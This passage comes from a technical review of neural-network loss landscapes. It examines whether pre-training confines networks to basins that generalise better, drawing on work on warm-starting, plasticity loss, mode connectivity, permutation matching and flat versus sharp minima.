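The same may apply to unsupervised pre-training. In their 2010 study, Erhan and colleagues did not raise the learning rate during fine-tuning to see whether the pre-trained network would leave its region. They chose the rate by validation error, which would tend to rule out any rate large enough to destroy a good start. Their pre-trained networks may have stayed in their regions partly because the tuning favoured learning rates too small to move them out.

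### Starting from half the data

Early training can do harm even when nothing is wrong with the early data. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) randomly split a training set in half. They trained one network on the first half until it converged, then continued training it on the whole set. They trained a second network on the whole set from random weights. The table gives both networks' accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images.

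| Model | Optimiser | Random start | Start from half the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Gradient descent | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Three-layer tanh network | Gradient descent | 39.0% | 37.4% |
| Three-layer tanh network | Adam | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Logistic regression | Gradient descent | 40.5% | 39.6% |
| Logistic regression | Adam | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The two ResNets fitted the training set equally well, so the starting point affected only generalisation. Erhan and colleagues took this pattern as the sign of a regulariser, but here the effect is harmful. Logistic regression, whose convex loss has no separate basins, suffered little. A few epochs on the first half were enough to harm generalisation, and adding weight decay in both phases didn't remove the gap.

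Ash and Adams also searched for learning rates and batch sizes that would close the gap. They found some, but networks trained with them took about as long to train as networks trained from scratch, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights. These networks generalised well because they had moved far from the starting point. So confinement isn't absolute here either, and in this case it hurt generalisation.

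Another remedy, which took less computation, was to multiply all the weights by a constant λ below 1 and add a little noise before training on the new data. With λ = 0.6, a ResNet that received CIFAR-10 images in batches of 1,000 was as accurate as one retrained from scratch each time, and it trained much faster. In a network of rectified units with L layers and no biases or normalisation, shrinking the weights multiplies the output scores by λᴸ (0.22 for three layers), so the network becomes less confident but predicts the same classes. The old examples then produce sizeable gradients again, whereas before the shrinking most of the gradient came from the new examples. If such a small change restores the ability to generalise, bad features can't have caused all the harm. Some of it came from the size of the weights. Erhan and colleagues likewise thought that growing weights make a region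 hard to leave.

Ash and Adams say that their findings don't contradict the work on unsupervised pre-training, which concerns cases with few labels. Their first phase of training used labels and gave the network no information that the second phase lacked.

### Order effects in language models

Hernandez and colleagues, who likened pre-training to extra fine-tuning data, also found that it can hurt small language models when there is plenty of fine-tuning data. They pre-trained transformers on 24 billion characters of text and fine-tuned them on Python code. Pre-training helped a great deal when there was little code. But with more than 100 million characters of code, the smallest models, with about a million weights, did better from a random start. For each model size, they estimated how much code a model would need to get within 1% of the loss it could reach with unlimited code. Even with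 10 or 100 times that amount, small pre-trained models did not match those trained from scratch.

Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, and compare pre-training to a bad initialisation from which the model has trouble recovering. Pre-training seems to confine the model here without helping it. However, they had tuned the training settings for models trained on ordinary text from a random start, and they acknowledge that better settings might allow recovery. Given Pawlak's result, the obvious change to try is a larger learning rate. They also say that large models could behave differently.

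Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, looked for the effect in models of 100 million to a billion weights. For the first half of training, each model was trained on either English or one other kind of material, which was computer code, mathematics, German or Finnish. For the second half, all the models were trained on the same mix of three batches of English for every batch of the other material. At every size, the models that began with English had a lower final loss on English.

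This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the English-first models also read more English, in 87.5% of their updates compared with 37.5% for the other models. Harwani and Zheng say that each half of training was largely long enough for the loss to converge. But the largest model processed only about 1.4 billion bytes in total, little more than one byte per weight, so extra English would probably have helped it at any stage.

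Their experiments on small image networks are better balanced. A network with two hidden layers first learned random labels for 30,000 updates, then trained for another 120,000, three quarters of them on the real task. Narrow networks ended up less accurate than those trained on the real task from the start, but the gap nearly vanished in wide ones. On the basin account, by contrast, pre-training should have its strongest effect in wide layers. The comparison is loose, since a network learns nothing useful from random labels, but it suggests that extra width can help a network overcome the effects of its early training.

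The narrow networks had also largely forgotten the random labels by the end of training, so early data can have a lasting effect even when the network no longer retains what it learned from them. Similarly, *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports that speech models switched abruptly from one language to another kept traces of the first that could help later learning, even where no measurable ability remained. The influence of training data does not always peak at the start. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that literary texts do much to move a model towards its final weights early in training, while difficult texts do so mainly in the middle.

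### Harder to fine-tune, but not stuck

Longer pre-training can also make a model worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. Models with 7 billion weights showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

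The saved versions came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text. Springer and colleagues therefore trained small models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in each run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had trained for longer.

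They explain this with the two-layer linear network of Saxe and colleagues, which learns strong modes first. Learning a mode of strength s lowers the squared error by s², but it also adds a direction in which noise increases the error. With noise of variance γ² on every weight of two d × d matrices, this increase is about 2dγ²s. Learning the mode therefore makes the noisy network worse whenever s is less than 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.5, so learning a mode of strength 0.3 lowers the error by 0.09 but adds about 0.15 through noise.

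This fragility is almost the opposite of confinement, because the weights can move but moving them destroys more of what the model had learned. A smaller learning rate limits the damage but also limits how well the model learns the new task. Someone who saw only the poorer final score could easily mistake the fragility for confinement.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured the ability to learn more directly. They trained models of 5 to 314 million weights (not counting the word embeddings) on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each at a time. After each round, they trained a copy on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and recorded how fast its loss fell. At first, training on the other languages mostly helped the models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model began to learn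 it more slowly, though the changes were small and the decline began later in larger models. According to the fitted curve, a model ten times as large can train on about 6.7 times as many tokens before it declines. For a model with a billion weights, the curve predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, roughly where Springer and colleagues found one. Three small models declined in the same way on a constant mixture of the eight languages, so the decline doesn't require abrupt changes in the data.

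These models could still learn Vietnamese, so their slower learning is not confinement either. The cause of the slowdown is uncertain. Average weight size tended to grow during training, but in one model it fell for several rounds while learning got worse, and in another it rose while learning improved. However, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay during pre-training led to better results after fine-tuning on six sets of reasoning problems, at each of three learning rates. The model with the best pre-training score was not always the best after fine-tuning. Restraining the weights therefore seems to keep a model adaptable, as the 2010 mechanism would suggest, although average weight size is a poor predictor of when learning will slow.

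## Do pre-trained and randomly started networks end in separate basins?

According to the basin account, pre-trained and randomly started networks end in different regions of weight space, and the loss between those regions is too high for gradient descent to cross. Erhan and colleagues compared the networks' outputs rather than their weights, because the order of hidden units in a layer is arbitrary and two networks can therefore have very different weights but compute the same function.

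### Mapping what 100 networks compute

They described each network by its outputs on the 10,000 MNIST test images, joined into one vector. With ten class probabilities per image, the vector has 100,000 entries. They recorded these vectors throughout training for 50 pre-trained and 50 randomly started networks, all with two hidden layers, so each training run became a series of points in function space.

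Two methods then reduced the trails to flat maps. One, t-SNE, is designed to keep close neighbours close, so distances between far-apart groups on its maps mean little. The other, Isomap, links each point to its nearest neighbours and is designed to preserve distances measured along these links, which gives a better picture of the overall layout.

The pre-trained and randomly started networks began in different regions of function space and stayed apart. On the t-SNE map, the runs within each group moved together for about seven epochs, then diverged and never came close to each other again. Erhan and colleagues take this divergence, which was more pronounced without pre-training, as a sign that each run heads for its own apparent local minimum. On the Isomap map, the pre-trained networks filled a much smaller region than the randomly started ones. The pre-trained networks became more alike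 during training, whereas the randomly started networks became less alike.

The maps are good evidence that the two groups compute different functions, but weaker evidence about minima. Test error hardly improved after the seventh epoch, and Erhan and colleagues suggest that the fanning out may mark the point where overfitting begins. If so, the runs could be overfitting in different ways without being in separate basins.

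The pre-trained region is also small partly because pre-trained networks make fewer errors. Two networks that each misclassify 137 test images can disagree about the class of at most 274, while two that each misclassify 177 can disagree about at most 354. That difference looks too small to explain a much smaller region, but the vectors also record how confident each network is, which could separate the groups further.

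Most importantly, the maps don't show the loss at points between two networks. Two networks that are far apart on the map could lie in one flat valley, so a gap between them doesn't prove that there is a barrier. Erhan and colleagues concede that it is difficult to guarantee that each run ends in a different minimum.

### The loss around one trained network

They also examined the training loss near the point where training ended, using Shapeset. Starting from the trained weights θ*, they moved along a unit vector v and measured the loss at θ* + αv, for α from −2.5 to 2.5. They tried seven directions, drawn at random from the gradients of stochastic gradient descent, in networks with one, two and three hidden layers.

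The curves were close to parabolas with the trained network near the bottom, which suggests it was at a local minimum rather than a saddle point or a plateau. They were slightly flatter after pre-training, and flatter in deeper networks.

Seven directions are far too few to prove that a point is a minimum. The curvature along any direction is a weighted average of the curvatures along the landscape's principal axes, one for each weight. Suppose a network has 10,000 weights, and the loss has a curvature of +1 along 9,900 axes and −1 along the other 100. The average curvature is then 0.98, so the loss curves upward along nearly every random direction, even though it curves downward along 100 axes. Gradient directions are probably even less likely to reveal the downward curvature, because gradients tend to be largest along strongly curved axes. Erhan and colleagues note that computing all the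 curvatures would give a more definite answer but would take a lot of computation.

The slight difference in flatness is also hard to interpret. Pre-training makes the weights larger, so a step of fixed length changes them by a smaller proportion.

### How a start can matter within a single basin

Even if every run ended at a true minimum, the minima could belong to one connected set. A small example shows that the starting point can affect generalisation in that case too.

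A linear model with two weights and one training example, x = (1, 1) with y = 2, has the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². The loss is zero wherever w₁ + w₂ = 2, so the minima form one unbroken line. Its slope is the same for both weights, so gradient descent changes them by equal amounts and their difference stays constant.

| Start | End | Training loss | Prediction for x = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
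| (1.5, 0) | (1.75, 0.25) | 0 | 1.75 |

If the true rule is y = 2x₁, the correct answer for x = (1, 0) is 2, so the model that started at (1.5, 0) generalises better. The starting point acted as a regulariser, even though there is only one basin and nothing traps the weights. The diagonal networks of Anguita and colleagues behave similarly.

Erhan and colleagues found that, on MNIST, pre-trained networks had lower test loss than randomly started ones at the same training loss. This is evidence that pre-training acts as a regulariser, but it is not evidence that the two kinds of network end in separate basins.

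More data would distinguish the two cases. If we add the training example x = (1, 0) with y = 2, only the weights (2, 0) fit both examples, and gradient descent reaches them from any start. Within a single basin, enough data remove the effect of the starting point, although in a very flat landscape this could require more training than anyone does in practice. We therefore need separate basins mainly to explain an advantage that persists however much data we add.

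### Measuring a barrier

The usual test for separate basins today is the loss barrier. *BUMP* (2026) gives the standard formula, which comes from Frankle and colleagues. For two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂ with roughly equal loss L, the barrier is

B = max L((1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)]

where the maximum is over all λ from 0 to 1. The two networks are linearly connected if B is close to zero.

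Without the condition of equal loss, the formula can give a barrier where there is only a slope. For example, if the losses at the two ends are 0.1 and 0.3 and the loss changes steadily between them, the formula gives a barrier of 0.1. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, avoid this by using a version from Entezari and colleagues, which subtracts the correspondingly weighted average of the two end losses from the loss at each point on the line.

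In the connected-minima example, the barrier between (1, 1) and (1.75, 0.25) is zero, although the two models make different predictions. Conversely, in the earlier two-weight network with the loss (1 − ab)², the solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function, but the midpoint (0, 0) has a loss of 1, so the barrier is 1. The basin account needs both a barrier and different functions, and neither implies the other.

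### Saddle points

In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) argued that minima with high training loss are rare in large networks. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both this paper and the 2010 one.

A point can be a minimum only if the loss doesn't curve downwards along any axis. If a coin toss decided the direction of curvature along each axis, the chance that all of them curve upwards would be 1 in 1,024 with ten axes and about 1 in 10³⁰¹ with a thousand. Real curvatures aren't independent coin tosses. Dauphin and colleagues drew on results from statistical physics, which suggest that upward curvature becomes more common as the loss falls. Nearly all points with zero slope and high loss should then be saddle points, while minima should have a loss close to the lowest possible. In small networks trained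 on shrunken MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they found that points with higher training error had a larger share of downward-curving axes, as expected.

This weakens the idea that random starts get trapped at high training loss, because a saddle point has a way down that a better optimiser can find. It weakens the basin account less, because that account depends on differences in test error, and Dauphin and colleagues' argument concerns only training loss. But it does make apparent local minima less convincing as evidence, since some of the runs that spread out on the t-SNE map may only have been slowing down near saddle points.

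### Curved paths between minima

A more direct challenge came in 2018, when Garipov and colleagues and, separately, Draxler and colleagues found that a curved path generally connects trained networks, with training and test loss roughly constant along it, as Juneja and colleagues summarise. One way to search for such a path is to place a third set of weights between the two networks, join it to each by a straight segment, and train it so that the loss stays low along both segments. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) uses a version of this method on language models trained on about 983 million tokens. The loss barrier was much lower along the bent path than along the straight one.

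Spare units help to explain why these paths exist. In the network with the loss (1 − ab)², every route from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) passes through a point where a = 0 and the loss is 1, so the two solutions are separate. If we add a second hidden unit with weights c and d, the network predicts ab + cd. We can then set a = b = cos t and c = d = sin t, and increase t from 0° to 180°. The prediction is cos²t + sin²t = 1 throughout, so the loss stays at zero while the first unit moves from (1, 1) to (−1, −1). The straight line between the same end points still has a barrier of 1.

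*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* also shows that the zero-loss solutions of a narrow network can form disconnected sets, and proves that two optimisers can end in different sets with a barrier between them. Strictly separate basins are therefore most plausible in narrow networks. This fits poorly with the 2010 account, because pre-training harmed narrow networks and helped wide ones.

If a low-loss path connects every pair of minima in a wide network, then the network has one large basin by the definition used so far, and much of the 2010 paper's language is wrong if taken literally. A pre-trained network could still be confined to one part of that basin, as in the connected-minima example, because gradient descent moves only where there is a slope, and a flat path has none along its length.

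Later researchers therefore usually require the low-loss path to be straight, which is a much stricter condition. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that straight lines between separately trained networks often cross a severe loss barrier. Low-loss straight lines are common when the networks share an early part of their training, or when researchers have renumbered one network's hidden units to match the other's.

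### Renumbering the hidden units

The units in a hidden layer of 800 can be ordered in about 10¹⁹⁷⁷ ways. Each ordering gives different weights but the same function, so every minimum has at least that many copies, apart from special cases such as identical units. Two training runs that reach the same solution will almost certainly reach different copies of it.

Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can produce a useless network if their hidden units are in different orders. Suppose that, for positive inputs, network A has one hidden unit that adds x₁ to the output and another that subtracts x₂, and that network B has the same two units in the opposite order. Halfway between A and B, both units receive half of each input and both output weights are zero, so the network always outputs 0. If we swap the two units in B, the networks become identical and the barrier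 between them disappears.

Entezari and colleagues suggested in 2021 that most barriers between trained networks may be of this kind. *BUMP* reports that in 2022 Ainsworth and colleagues removed the barrier between two networks by renumbering the units of one. According to *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026), one way to find a suitable numbering is to look for the one that brings the two networks' weights closest together.

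Transformers allow further changes of this kind. For instance, one can rotate the signals passed between layers and undo the rotation in the weights applied to them. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, used gradient descent to search for changes that preserve both networks' functions but lower the loss on the line between them. They tested pairs of vision transformers trained on ImageNet and pairs of Pythia language models. The two networks in each pair came from separate training runs. The table gives the loss barriers.

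| Model | No matching | Matched by similarity of weights | Matched by lowering the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, small | 6.58 | 6.58 | 1.11 |
| Vision transformer, large | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 14 million weights | 9.89 | 8.17 | 0.86 |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

Without matching, the typical (geometric mean) probability that the Pythia model with 160 million weights gives the correct next token drops at the barrier to about 1/530 of its value at the ends. With the best matching, it drops by only 16%. Matching by similarity of weights hardly helped, so the simpler methods for small networks don't carry over to these models.

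Most of the apparent separation thus came from how the two networks' weights were written down, though this doesn't hold equally for every model. The barrier stayed low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights but was significantly higher for OLMo with 7 billion. Li and Shen suspect that training data, initialisation and the course of optimisation also matter.

This greatly reduces the number of basins that matter to the basin account. Copies of a minimum have the same test error, so it makes no difference which copy a run ends in. Pre-training can help by selecting a basin only if some basins still differ after matching. Erhan and colleagues compared functions because they knew about these copies. Li and Shen matched networks that had the same kind of training, so their results don't show how well a pre-trained network would match a randomly started one.

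### Fine-tuning from the same pre-trained weights

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, measured barriers after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet on chest X-rays or on one of three sets of images with the same 345 classes of object: photographs, clip art and quick line drawings. They also trained the same network from random weights. Each task had 50,000 training images.

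There was no barrier between two networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights, and some networks on the line between their weights were slightly better than either. Two networks trained from random weights had a clear barrier between them, which was only slightly smaller when both started from the same random weights.

The fine-tuned networks also stayed closer together. The table gives the distance between pairs of networks, measured over all the weights.

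| Task | Two fine-tuned networks | Two from random starts | Fine-tuned and pre-trained weights | Random start and pre-trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 | 237 | 598 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 | 157 | 812 |
| Line drawings | 219 | 777 | 195 | 785 |
| Photographs | 193 | 815 | 165 | 797 |

On clip art, fine-tuning moved the weights a distance of about 157. Two runs that moved that far in unrelated directions would have ended about 222 apart. The actual runs ended 178 apart, so they must have moved partly in the same direction.

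A short line has less room for a barrier than a long one, which could explain some of the contrast. But length doesn't explain the X-ray result, where two randomly started networks were only slightly further apart than two fine-tuned ones and still had a barrier between them. A difference in learning rate doesn't seem to be the reason either. Fine-tuning generally worked better with smaller rates, but on the X-rays the randomly started networks had barriers at both rates tested.

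Curved paths of low loss can join almost any two solutions, so Neyshabur and colleagues define a basin as a convex region in which the loss is nearly constant and outside which it rises. On the three tasks for which they give figures, each pair of fine-tuned networks shared a basin. On photographs, test error within the basin averaged 21.1% and typically deviated from that by less than 0.4 percentage points. Pairs of randomly started networks did not share a basin.

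The result held even across tasks. When one network was fine-tuned on photographs and the other on line drawings, test accuracy on clip art was higher midway along the line between them than at either end. Neyshabur and colleagues infer that networks fine-tuned on any of the three kinds of picture lie in the same basin.

This strongly supports the claim that fine-tuning stays in the region where it starts. It fits Frankle and colleagues' findings from copying a network partway through training, since the pre-trained weights are in effect a copy made very late. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) makes the same argument for language models, whose fine-tuned versions share a long training history and differ only in a final update. It adds that having so many weights may make straight low-loss lines more likely, although neither the shared history nor the number of weights guarantees them.

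The rest of the basin account has weaker support. Two randomly started networks had a barrier between them even when their starting weights were identical. A barrier between a pre-trained network and a randomly started one therefore wouldn't show that pre-training had led to a different kind of region.

The design also differs from the 2010 one in that ImageNet pre-training uses labels and all the fine-tuned networks in a comparison started from the same pre-trained weights. Each of the 50 pre-trained digit networks had its own random seed and its own pre-training. The large unmatched barriers that Li and Shen found between separately trained models suggest that the digit networks had barriers between them too. If so, pre-training led to many separate regions with similar functions rather than to one good basin, which would fit the Isomap map.

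### BERT and the path from start to finish

BERT is closer to unsupervised pre-training in that it learns from unlabelled text, mainly by filling in masked words. In *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a version with 345 million weights on four text tasks and trained the same network from random weights. They plotted the training loss on a plane through the starting weights. One axis pointed to the weights after training on the task, and the other to those after training on a different task.

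From the pre-trained start, the loss tended to fall steadily to an end point in a wide area of low loss, whereas the loss surface from a random start was rougher and its low area narrower. After BERT had been fine-tuned for five epochs on a small paraphrase data set, 20 more epochs left it close to the same solution. Resetting the lowest eight of its 24 layers to their pre-trained values also did little harm. This is similar to the 2010 digit networks, whose first-layer filters hardly changed.

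The plots show that fine-tuned BERT stays near its start, but they can't show that it is cut off from the solutions reached from random weights, because none of the lines joins two trained networks. A ridge on such a plot is not necessarily an obstacle. On the paraphrase data, the run from random weights appears to cross one, but it could move in 345 million dimensions and may have gone around a ridge that looks unavoidable in two. The comparison also favours BERT, because Hao and colleagues kept most of the settings recommended for fine-tuning when they trained from random weights.

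### Several basins from one pre-trained start

Networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights do not always end in the same basin. Juneja and colleagues compared many fine-tuned copies of a smaller BERT model that differed only in the order of the training examples and the random initial weights of the new output layer. On each of three text tasks, some pairs of copies had large barriers between them.

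One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The dog scared the cat" implies that the cat was scared by the dog, but not that the dog was scared by the cat. A model that only checks for shared words gets the second case wrong. Ordinary test sets contain few such cases, so Juneja and colleagues used a set of sentence pairs designed to expose this shortcut.

They grouped the models by what they call the convexity gap, the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between two models, and found two clusters. Models in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treated a sentence more like an unordered collection of words. A model's cluster was a good predictor of its score on the special test. Clusters also predicted generalisation on a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing.

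They also tracked the models during fine-tuning on that task. Some models that used shortcuts but lay near the edge of their cluster drifted towards the better cluster. Models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it, so longer training would probably not have moved them to the other.

This is the closest match to what Erhan and colleagues described in 2010, where training runs stay trapped in separate regions and networks in different regions generalise differently. But it also shows that pre-training doesn't determine which region a network ends in, because the same pre-trained weights could lead to either cluster, depending on the random details of fine-tuning.

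Juneja and colleagues measured the barriers on validation loss, but gradient descent follows training loss, so a rise in validation loss doesn't necessarily block a training run. The models' behaviour during fine-tuning is therefore better evidence of trapping than the barriers are.

### What "basin" means for large language models

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, use "basin" in another sense. They added random noise to all the weights of a trained model and recorded its scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. In models with about 7 or 8 billion weights, the scores hardly changed until the noise reached a certain level, then collapsed. Chen and colleagues call the region of stable scores a basin. It was larger in larger models and widened during pre-training. In a model with 0.5 billion weights,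 the scores declined smoothly, with no clear edge.

The flat bottom and sharp edge appear mainly when each answer is scored as right or wrong. The landscape was smooth under measures based on the probabilities of the answers, since noise can lower a model's confidence in an answer without changing the answer. Chen and colleagues argue that this is only part of the explanation, since noisy models often wrote quite different sentences and still reached the correct result.

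Adding random noise to the weights also gives little information about the direction in which fine-tuning moves them. Chen and colleagues found directions in which a short step destroyed all the abilities they tested. Fine-tuning on data similar to the original training data preserved the model's abilities for longer than fine-tuning on different data. A basin in this sense is a region around one model where its abilities survive, so finding one doesn't show whether a barrier separates that model from another good one.

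In *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on medical reasoning. They found that the loss followed a shallow parabola along the line through the original and fine-tuned weights. Continuing well past the fine-tuned model raised the loss to about three times its original value. This would be expected if both models lie in the same valley, but the experiment included no model trained from a different starting point.

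### Different tasks and different training methods

Much of the current interest in barriers comes from model merging, which combines several networks by averaging their weights. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that merging two networks does not raise the loss if there is no barrier on the line between them, so it matters in practice whether fine-tuned models share a basin. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) wrongly credits Neyshabur and colleagues with a theorem that models fine-tuned from the same weights stay in one basin, whatever the task or settings. Neyshabur and colleagues reported experiments and proved no such theorem, and the BERT results are counterexamples to the claim.

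Lu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about models fine-tuned on different tasks. In *Model Merging on Loss Landscape*, they warn that simply averaging the weights can produce a model on a high-loss barrier, and they illustrate this with a drawing of three tasks whose low-loss areas only partly overlap. But their theory assumes that, on each task's loss, all the fine-tuned models lie in one connected region where the loss changes little.

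These views conflict less than they seem to, because each task has its own loss landscape. Neyshabur and colleagues used photographs, clip art and line drawings of the same classes, so a network trained on one kind of picture already worked somewhat on the others. When tasks are unrelated, the network at one end of the line may itself have a high loss on the other task, so a poor average doesn't necessarily mean there is a barrier in between.

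Different training methods can also lead to different end points in the same landscape. In *Understanding Clipping in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, with a method that estimates slopes from loss values alone. When they limited the influence of each training example, the weights took a different path from the same pre-trained start, and accuracy on one task rose from 80.9% to about 82.8%. They suggest that the two paths may lead to different basins, but their results also allow a simpler explanation, that both paths end in the same basin. Training without the limit stopped near a minimum of the training loss, and adding the limit made it stop where that loss was higher. Because the limit changes how much each example counts, the method no longer minimises the ordinary loss and can stop elsewhere on the slopes of the same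 basin.

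## Why would the chosen region generalise better?

If pre-training starts a network in a particular region of weight space and fine-tuning stays there, this explains the lower test error only if networks in that region generalise better. They might do so because the region is flat, meaning that the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from the minimum, or because the weights there compute features that predict the label. Flatness is a property of the loss surface, so one can measure it without knowing what the network has learned.

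### The argument for flat minima

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who in 1997 defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space with roughly constant error. They argued that weights in such a region can be specified less precisely. A weight that can change by 0.1 without affecting the loss needs only one decimal place, while one that has to be right to within 0.0001 needs four. A network at a flat minimum therefore has a shorter description, which leaves less room to store accidents of the training set.

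A more pictorial version starts with the loss surface for new data, which differs slightly from the one for the training data. Suppose its minimum lies a distance s from the training minimum, in a direction with curvature h. The trained network's loss on new data is then about ½hs² higher than at the new minimum. With s = 0.1, this extra loss is 0.01 if the curvature is 2, and 0.5 if it is 100.

This would fit the basin account well, because Erhan and colleagues found slightly flatter loss curves around pre-trained networks, and Hao and colleagues found a wider region of low loss around fine-tuned BERT. But the argument depends on s being the same at flat and sharp minima, which can be far from true.

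### One function with two curvatures

The earlier two-weight network, which predicts the product ab, now has the loss ½(ab − 1)², so its minima are the points where ab = 1. At these points, the matrix of second derivatives has b² and a² on its diagonal and 1 in the other two places. The curvature of the loss is therefore 0 along the curve of minima and a² + b² perpendicular to it.

| Minimum (a, b) | Prediction | Largest curvature | Loss after a step of 0.1 in the steepest direction | Largest stable learning rate |
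|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0.011 | 1 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | 100.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The second minimum is 50 times as sharp as the first, but both networks compute the same function, so they make the same errors on any data. If the right answer on new data is 1.1 instead of 1, both have a loss of 0.005. The nearest weights that give 1.1 are 0.069 away from (1, 1) but only 0.010 away from (10, 0.1). The shorter distance offsets the higher curvature, so the loss is the same at both minima.

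Dinh and colleagues show that the same thing happens in networks of rectified units. A rectifier satisfies max(0, αz) = α max(0, z) for any positive α, so multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves every output unchanged. A suitable α can make the largest curvature at a minimum arbitrarily large.

Measuring flatness by volume doesn't help either. In the two-weight network, the loss stays below 0.005 wherever ab lies between 0.9 and 1.1. This strip narrows as a grows, but every tenfold increase in a adds the same area of 0.46, so the total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that every minimum of a rectifier network with one hidden layer has an infinite volume of this kind, unless all the weights in a layer are zero, so these minima are all equally flat by this measure.

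The rescaling argument doesn't apply directly to the digit networks of 2010, because multiplying a sigmoid's input by α doesn't multiply its output by α. But curvature still depends on the units used to measure the weights. Pre-trained networks have larger weights, so the slightly flatter curves of 2010 are hard to interpret.

The objection shows that flatness alone can't make a network generalise, but the sharp minima in the proof come from deliberate rescaling. Flatness could still correlate with good generalisation among the minima that ordinary training reaches.

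### Attempts to repair the measure

One way to keep rescaling of the layers from changing the flatness measure is to multiply each layer's curvature by the squared size of its weights, as in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). In the two-weight network, the curvature with respect to a is b², so the product is a²b² = 1 at both minima.

Other changes that preserve the function can still distort estimates of flatness. A softmax layer gives the same probabilities if the same number is added to all its totals. Totals of 2 and 0 give 0.88 and 0.12, and so do totals of 5 and 3. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) examines a popular approximation to a flatness measure that corrects for layer size. Such shifts leave the exact measure unchanged but can make the approximation grow without limit. Fixing one class's weights at zero, a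 standard convention, doubles the approximation on average. When Opazo used the approximation as a training penalty, networks that made identical predictions received updates that changed their predictions in different ways.

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, prefer to count the low-loss solutions near a given one, a quantity physicists call local entropy. They regard this as a way around the rescaling problem. It works well for networks whose weights can take only a few fixed values, where no rescaling is possible. But with continuous weights, counting solutions within a fixed distance has the same weakness as measuring curvature. In the two-weight network, the strip of good solutions is about 0.14 wide at (1, 1) and 0.02 wide at (10, 0.1).

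Flatness can also change without deliberate rescaling. In *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), a fully connected network on MNIST kept getting flatter after it had fitted the training set, although its function and training error stayed the same. A likely reason is that the network became more confident in its predictions. For a two-class output, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the output unit's total input is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. This curvature falls from 0.0099 at p = 0.99 to 0.0001 at p = 0.9999.

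Sharp minima do not always generalise badly either. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports artificial tasks on which both flat and sharp models generalise perfectly, and proposes that sharpness reflects how complicated the learned function is. If so, a task that needs an intricate boundary between classes may need a sharp solution.

### Whether gradient descent leads to flat minima

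The learning rate partly explains why a network would end up in a flat region. Gradient descent is unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature, so at a learning rate of 0.1 it could settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1). Noise from small batches may also contribute. According to Huang and Deng, it is strongest in the most sharply curved directions, so it drives the weights out of sharp minima more readily than out of flat ones.

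In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) argue that this preference for flat minima is a side effect. They study deep linear networks with noisy labels, whose minima can be arbitrarily sharp. At a small learning rate η, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) approximately minimises the loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of the gradient on a batch. Among minima with equal loss, SGD therefore ends where the gradient varies least from batch to batch.

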